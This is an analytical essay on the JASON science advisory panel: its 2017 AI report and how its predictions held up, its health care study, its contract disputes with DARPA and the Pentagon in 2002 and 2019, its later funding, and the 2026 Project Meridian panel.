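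The panel was less consistent about self-driving cars. In its summary, JASON wrote that policy was now holding them back more than technology was. In the chapter on military uses, it wrote that their performance was "only now becoming acceptable in benign environments" and that autonomous military vehicles would take at least a decade of hard work. It mentioned difficulties such as snow, misleading old lane markings, and traffic lights that change when a convoy is halfway through. The more cautious assessment proved better. Carchidi reports that in December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo was licensed in only a limited number of cities. When a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, some of its cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on, and the company suspended its service for the day.

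### Two meanings of autonomy

JASON complained that "autonomy" had two different meanings: the freedom to set one's own goals, as people do and as an AGI might, and acting automatically by following rules in response to sensor data, even when the rules and data are complicated. The panel thought the Pentagon confused the public by talking about "autonomous weapons". Its examples were an unmanned Navy jet that could land on an aircraft carrier, a 130-foot robot ship for tracking submarines, and a South Korean sentry robot that could demand a password and shoot anyone who got it wrong. In its view, all three were automatic and "not even a small step" towards machines with their own goals.

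This description of those weapons was fair, but an automated sentry can shoot the wrong person even if it has no goals of its own. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* quoted the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who agreed with JASON that existential threats were unlikely in the near term but called autonomous weapons a crucial issue and wanted a treaty to prevent an arms race.

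The distinction has also become harder to apply. Companies now sell AI "agents" that choose many of the steps toward a goal set by the user. They have more freedom than the sentry, but they don't normally choose the goal. This freedom may be enough to cause trouble. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control.

### The recommendations

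JASON made six recommendations to the Pentagon:

1. Keep track of the fastest-moving areas of AI, including but not only deep learning, and invest in basic research on them.
2. Support the development of AI engineering as a discipline, with a particular focus on the "ilities".
3. Keep the AGI portfolio modest, and give significant support to AI that helps people do their work better.
4. Organise and label the Pentagon's own large data sets for research, and save operational data wherever possible.
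5. Provide researchers with central resources, including labelled data and large groups of GPUs.
6. Look for breakthrough uses of AI in small embedded devices, and consider investing in special chips if there are any.

The Pentagon later did several things along these lines. In 2017 it started Project Maven, which labelled drone footage to train recognition software. In 2018 it set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later built a shared platform for data and computing. In 2019 DARPA began a programme on defending AI systems against deceptive inputs like the altered panda.

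None of this shows that JASON was responsible. A Pentagon spokesperson told Motherboard only in general terms that the department considered all the panel's reports when deciding what research to fund. DARPA and the military research laboratories had also briefed JASON, so some of the ideas may have come from the Pentagon.

### Was the alarm uninformed?

Most public attention went to a few paragraphs about existential risk. In January 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many others had signed an open letter about the benefits and dangers of AI. JASON wrote that most computer scientists considered the claims of existential threats "at best uninformed". It reasoned that the claims were about AGI, that AGI was a small area of research, and that the technologies behind the AI boom "may impact AGI only modestly".

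Some readers doubted AGI more strongly than JASON had. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that a robot revolt might be permanently fictional, whereas JASON had reported only "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI. Andrew Owen Martin, an AI analyst, told Motherboard that AGI was not possible.

JASON was right that few researchers worked on AGI, but the size of a field is a weak guide to its future. The panel itself observed in the same report that neural networks had long been a marginal part of AI before they became the dominant approach.

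The prediction that deep learning would have only a modest effect on AGI has failed. Researchers introduced the transformer within months of the report. OpenAI released its first transformer-based language model in 2018 and ChatGPT in 2022, and models of this kind can now write essays and software and answer questions. Even Carchidi, who is not an enthusiast, thinks the old division between "narrow" and "general" models looks quaint.

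JASON explained that a network could learn language by reading sentences and predicting each next word. Today's language models start their training this way, and the method needs no human labels because the text supplies the answers. But the panel mentioned it only briefly, in a part of the report about coping with small data sets, and described the shortage of labelled data as perhaps the biggest obstacle to using deep learning. Elsewhere, the panel considered whether a passer-by would tip an accordion player shown in a photograph. No machine could discuss that question in 2016, but JASON thought that deep learning might do so with enough data about human behaviour.

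The alarm would have been informed even if deep learning had stalled. The expert panel that JASON quoted in support had found no "imminent" threat, which does not rule out a later one. The sponsor's request attributed the concerns to "many leading AI researchers", and Stuart Russell, who briefed JASON on the prospects for general intelligence, had signed the open letter. JASON's chapter on the "ilities" also gave reason to worry, because a network whose behavior people can't verify is more dangerous when it is more capable.

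Many people inside the AI companies are now worried. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over the danger of human extinction, and that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade above 10% (Ali, 2026). DeepMind's Demis Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026).

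These are opinions, and company leaders have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but their recent forecasts have been fairly accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. This weakens the evidence from a March 2025 survey, cited in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

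Some informed people still reject the alarm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. Carchidi cites their observation that new technology spreads more slowly where failures are dangerous. Their argument is stronger than JASON's because it doesn't depend on deep learning staying narrow, though it does depend on companies and governments being careful. Security experts interviewed in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) want tighter oversight rather than panic.

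### The health care study

In December 2017 JASON published a second AI study, *Artificial Intelligence for Health and Health Care*, for the Department of Health and Human Services. By then deep networks had matched specialists at a few well-defined tasks, such as finding signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. JASON thought AI could help with much more, including through phone apps. It also thought AI would need good data, since a program that learns from doctors' diagnoses can't be expected to do better than those diagnoses. It wanted AI tools to go through the same kind of peer-reviewed research as other new medical techniques, partly to protect patients from inadequately tested products.

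## The Pentagon contract: the breaks of 2002 and 2019, and what followed

In 2019, fifteen months after JASON finished its health care study, the Pentagon decided not to replace the panel's umbrella contract. JASON had a similar break with DARPA in 2002, after a dispute over who could join the panel.

### The break with DARPA

Late in 2001 DARPA told JASON to admit three people it had chosen. According to *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers* (Puzzanghera, 2002), two were Silicon Valley executives, one from an internet business and one from a computer firm, and the third was an engineer from the Washington area. JASON rejected all three. It expected its members to be tenured professors at research universities with significant research behind them, and to commit to the long summer session. DARPA then cancelled its contract with JASON, worth $1.5 million a year.

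DARPA's director, Tony Tether, would not discuss the dispute. An agency spokesperson said JASON had stuck to physics when DARPA's needs had moved to information technology. Jasons replied that nearly 40% of them had doctorates in fields other than physics, and that the panel had produced ten reports on biology between 1997 and 2001. This only partly answered the criticism, because biology isn't information technology and most members were still physicists. The tenure rule also excluded nearly everyone who worked in industry, including computer experts. But DARPA had done more than ask for more computer scientists, and several Jasons thought it wanted some control over the panel's agenda. Congressional staff widely saw the cancellation as political, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). Some of JASON's findings were awkward for the Bush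 administration's positions on missile defence and nuclear testing, though this is weak evidence of why DARPA acted.

DARPA provided less than half of JASON's budget. Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, in *Essentially Annihilated*, put the contribution from the Department of Energy and other agencies at $2.25 million a year. But much of that money reached JASON through the Pentagon contract, so losing DARPA put all of it at risk. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to the leaders of two House committees asking them to reinstate the panel. He argued in the letter, which appears in AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002), that the advice would stop being objective if the Pentagon chose the members.

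Defense Research and Engineering, the office that supervised DARPA, rescued JASON with a $3.3 million contract signed on 10 May 2002, in time for the summer study, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). JASON's chair, Steven Koonin, had expected less than $1.5 million from the office, so the total probably included money from other agencies. JASON continued to choose its own members.

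### Spring 2019

By 2019 an under secretary, Michael Griffin, ran that office, which still held the umbrella contract. *Inside a Trump-era purge of military scientists at a legendary think tank* (Levinson, 2019), a Reuters investigation, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Prothom Alo also published it as *Trump's war on science*.

The contract was due to expire on 31 March. The Pentagon had started arranging a replacement the previous November, MITRE submitted its proposal in January, and the Pentagon promised a reply by 16 March. MITRE heard nothing until 28 March, when a contracting officer sent it a letter, *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* (Hilton, 2019). Hilton wrote that Griffin's office now needed one study instead of several, so a new umbrella contract did "not make economic sense at this time". The study would be about electronic warfare and would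 probably take place around Washington, far from La Jolla. Hilton enclosed a modification to keep the old contract open for it, but would not extend the separate management order, which paid for running all of JASON's studies and meetings.

The Pentagon sent its decision to MITRE in a letter on 28 March, and the news came out on 9 April. Some accounts, such as Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019), give the earlier date for the announcement. At a House hearing on 9 April, Jim Cooper, the Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Strategic Forces subcommittee, asked the head of NNSA, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" the contract. FAS reported that she knew something had happened and had asked her staff to find out more.

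Pentagon spokesperson Heather Babb told Defense One that the department had not terminated the contract (*The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*). This was technically true, because the department had let the contract expire instead. Babb confirmed that the management order would run out on 30 April, leaving the department with no contract with MITRE for JASON. According to the International Business Times, MITRE would have to stop accepting studies, give up the space it leased for them and archive the panel's records.

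The decision affected more than the Pentagon's own studies. Seven agencies had asked for 15 studies that summer, including one on ageing plutonium that Congress had required NNSA to commission. Without the umbrella contract, agencies would have to negotiate separate contracts with MITRE, which usually took months, and the summer study was about two months away. JASON also needed many customers to cover its fixed costs. One person familiar with the programme told Defense One that it was set up for 10 to 15 studies a year and could not run on just one.

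Gordon-Hagerty offered to take over the contract. To gain time, she asked Griffin's office to extend the old one by a month. Levinson reports that the extension would have cost the office nothing, because JASON had enough money in the bank, but Griffin refused to sign. His office had also turned down a meeting request from Ellen Williams, then JASON's vice-chair and soon to be its chair.

On 25 April NNSA published a notice that it intended to give MITRE a temporary contract to run JASON until the end of January 2020, as Defense News' *Nuclear weapons agency moves to save Jason advisory group* (2019) reported. Because of the notice, MITRE agreed to pay for the programme itself until the contract was ready. On 3 May senators and representatives from both parties wrote to the acting Secretary of Defense, Patrick Shanahan, asking for a permanent solution. They didn't insist that Griffin's office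 take JASON back, and FAS agreed that forcing the panel on an indifferent sponsor would be pointless.

NNSA signed its contract on 6 June. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019) describes an eight-month, $5 million agreement for three studies, on cyber security, detecting nuclear explosions at high altitude, and the ageing of the plutonium cores in warheads. Unlike the Pentagon's contract, it was for NNSA's use only. Even so, FAS lists a 2019 JASON study for the National Science Foundation.

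### Was it about money?

The Pentagon said that its research office needed fewer studies and that giving up the umbrella contract would save money. Babb added in a statement to Defense News (*Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract*, 2019) that the department still wanted independent technical advice. Outsiders can't check how many studies Griffin's office needed, but even if it needed fewer, it didn't have to close the contract to everyone else.

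The financial argument is weak. JASON cost the government about $8 million a year, but Williams called the Pentagon's reasoning "ridiculous" because other agencies paid for their own studies. Bloomberg Government appears to contradict her by attributing all spending on the contract from fiscal 2014 to 2018 to the Pentagon, but the other agencies probably transferred their money to the Pentagon, which then paid MITRE.

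The Pentagon may have had to cover some of the overhead, for which Congress later authorised $3 million in a single year. If the cost was similar in 2019, dropping JASON would have saved about $3 in every $100,000 of the $104 billion the Pentagon was requesting for research and engineering. Griffin also refused a free extension, which saving money can't explain.

Critics thought the Pentagon was tired of hearing unwelcome advice. Steven Aftergood of FAS told NPR, in a story WJCT carried as *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*, that JASON offered "the opposite of cheerleading". He also saw a wider trend. The day after Hilton's letter, the government gave notice that it was closing two other scientific boards, one of which had advised the Navy for 73 years. In June President Trump ordered agencies to cut a third of their advisory committees. Earlier administrations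 had also cut boards. Robert Gates, Secretary of Defense under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, closed a handful, and a former defence official told Levinson that Gates thought senior officers were losing too much time rebutting the boards' recommendations.

Another theory was about missile defence. Griffin had played a central part in the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for weapons in space, and still supported space-based missile defence. JASON had long been sceptical of such systems. It had found weaknesses in the Pentagon's missile defence tests in 2010 and was planning a study of space-based defence for the summer of 2019. Sixteen days before Hilton's letter, the Pentagon had set up a Space Development Agency under Griffin. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thought Griffin was frustrated by objections he considered silly.

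This gives Griffin a plausible motive, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The evidence that he was responsible for the decision is much stronger. In the letter, Hilton doesn't name him but attributes the change to his office's needs. Levinson interviewed JASON's outgoing and incoming chairs and officials at both agencies, and saw some of the emails. Griffin declined to comment, and Babb had nothing to add when Levinson asked about the refused extension.

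Not everyone thought JASON was worth saving. A former intelligence official told Defense News of having come across only one JASON study in more than ten years, and said its findings "didn't really represent reality". The official also doubted that anyone had a sinister motive for ending the contract. One bad study is weak evidence about a panel that produces more than ten a year, but it is striking that someone could work in intelligence for so long and see only one.

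Jill Aitoro, the editor of Defense News, made a broader case there in *Pentagon's Jason group is not worth mourning* (2019). She argued that the Pentagon had many other sources of expertise, including the national academies, the think tank RAND, DARPA, and companies such as Palantir and SpaceX, and that JASON could still bid for work. In practice it couldn't, because MITRE was about to close the operation that would have done the bidding. Her main argument was better, since the Pentagon did have other experts to consult. But as Aitoro acknowledged, some of them have corporate interests, and a company that sells a weapon has little incentive to tell the Pentagon that the weapon won't work.

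### How Congress restored the contract

Congress overruled the Pentagon in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019. It told the department to engage JASON "on an ongoing basis" on science, technology and national security, including ways to defeat "existential and technologically-amplified threats". It also required studies of options for replacing the W78 nuclear warhead and of electronic warfare, the one subject Griffin's office had still wanted JASON to examine.

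According to FAS, Congress wrote the legislation expecting the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees buying and maintaining equipment, to manage the contract instead of Griffin. The legislators who negotiated the final text also wrote that they expected an arrangement similar to JASON's previous contracts. Without that guidance, the Pentagon might have claimed to comply by ordering one study at a time, which would not have helped the other agencies.

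The Pentagon took more than a year to put the new contract in place. In the meantime, NNSA kept JASON going with a temporary contract that grew to $12 million and lasted until March 2021, according to Federal Compass' *Contract Award to MITRE Corporation for Program Management and Logistic Support*. Despite the new law, the Pentagon requested no money for JASON in its fiscal 2021 budget. The House added $3 million for overheads, FAS reported in December 2020. By then the Pentagon had said it would hold a competition for the management contract, which MITRE won early in 2021. The award notice, reproduced in Defense Daily's *Contract Award*, names the acquisition office as the customer and allows for individual studies, so JASON had an umbrella contract again about two years after Hilton's letter.

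### JASON since 2022

Contract records show that JASON continued to operate after January 2022, when a public archive of its reports ends. By March 2026 the government had committed $46.0 million under the 2021 contract, according to HigherGov. That is about $9 million a year, compared with an average of $6.6 million between fiscal 2014 and 2020, though inflation accounts for some of the increase. The contract's description includes studies of space systems, cyber security, unusual sensors, pulsed power and ageing plutonium.

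Orders placed by then totaled $52.3 million, more than the original ceiling. In March 2026 the Pentagon published a notice that it had needed to raise the limit. GovContractFinder lists the notice as *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026), using the administration's new name for the Defense Department. Despite the view Griffin's office took in 2019, the government as a whole was buying more from JASON than before.

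It is less clear which part of the Pentagon is now in charge. The 2021 award notice named Acquisition and Sustainment, but HigherGov lists Research and Engineering, Griffin's old office, as the buyer. JASON may have moved back there, or the database may be wrong.

JASON's position in December 2026 is also uncertain. The Pentagon had extended the period for placing orders under the umbrella contract only to 27 August. However, in March it had placed a one-year management order worth up to $7.0 million, and HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026) gives its end date as 28 February 2027. Unless the Pentagon has ended that order early, MITRE is still running JASON and can support studies that agencies have already ordered. The management order outlasted the umbrella contract by one month in 2019, but this time the gap is six months, which leaves more time to find a solution.

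The Pentagon evidently wanted JASON to continue. In its May 2026 notice, it asked university-affiliated and federally funded research centres whether they would be interested in managing the panel after August, but it did not award a contract. It planned to exclude other bidders because of "the need for unbiased research", according to HigherGov. The public notices do not show whether the Pentagon has since signed a new contract or extended the old one again, so it is unclear whether agencies can currently order new studies.

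### Project Meridian

The Pentagon chose a very different group for Project Meridian, its latest study of future warfare, which covers automated and AI-powered weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, would lead it. They have 120 days to produce a classified report and some public findings, according to *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026). *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) points out that both companies could profit from the recommendations, since SpaceX launches the Pentagon's satellites and Anduril sells it interceptors and drones. In November three watchdog groups sued, arguing that the panel is unbalanced and breaks the federal law on advisory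 committees. They have asked the court to halt the panel's work, according to a press release from one of the groups, *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026).

Hegseth justifies the project by saying that American innovators are an advantage the country's adversaries lack. People who build AI weapons know things that professors may not, and JASON heard from only one company employee for its 2017 study of AI. But JASON could listen to that employee without giving him a vote on the conclusions, whereas Musk and Luckey are in charge of the new study.
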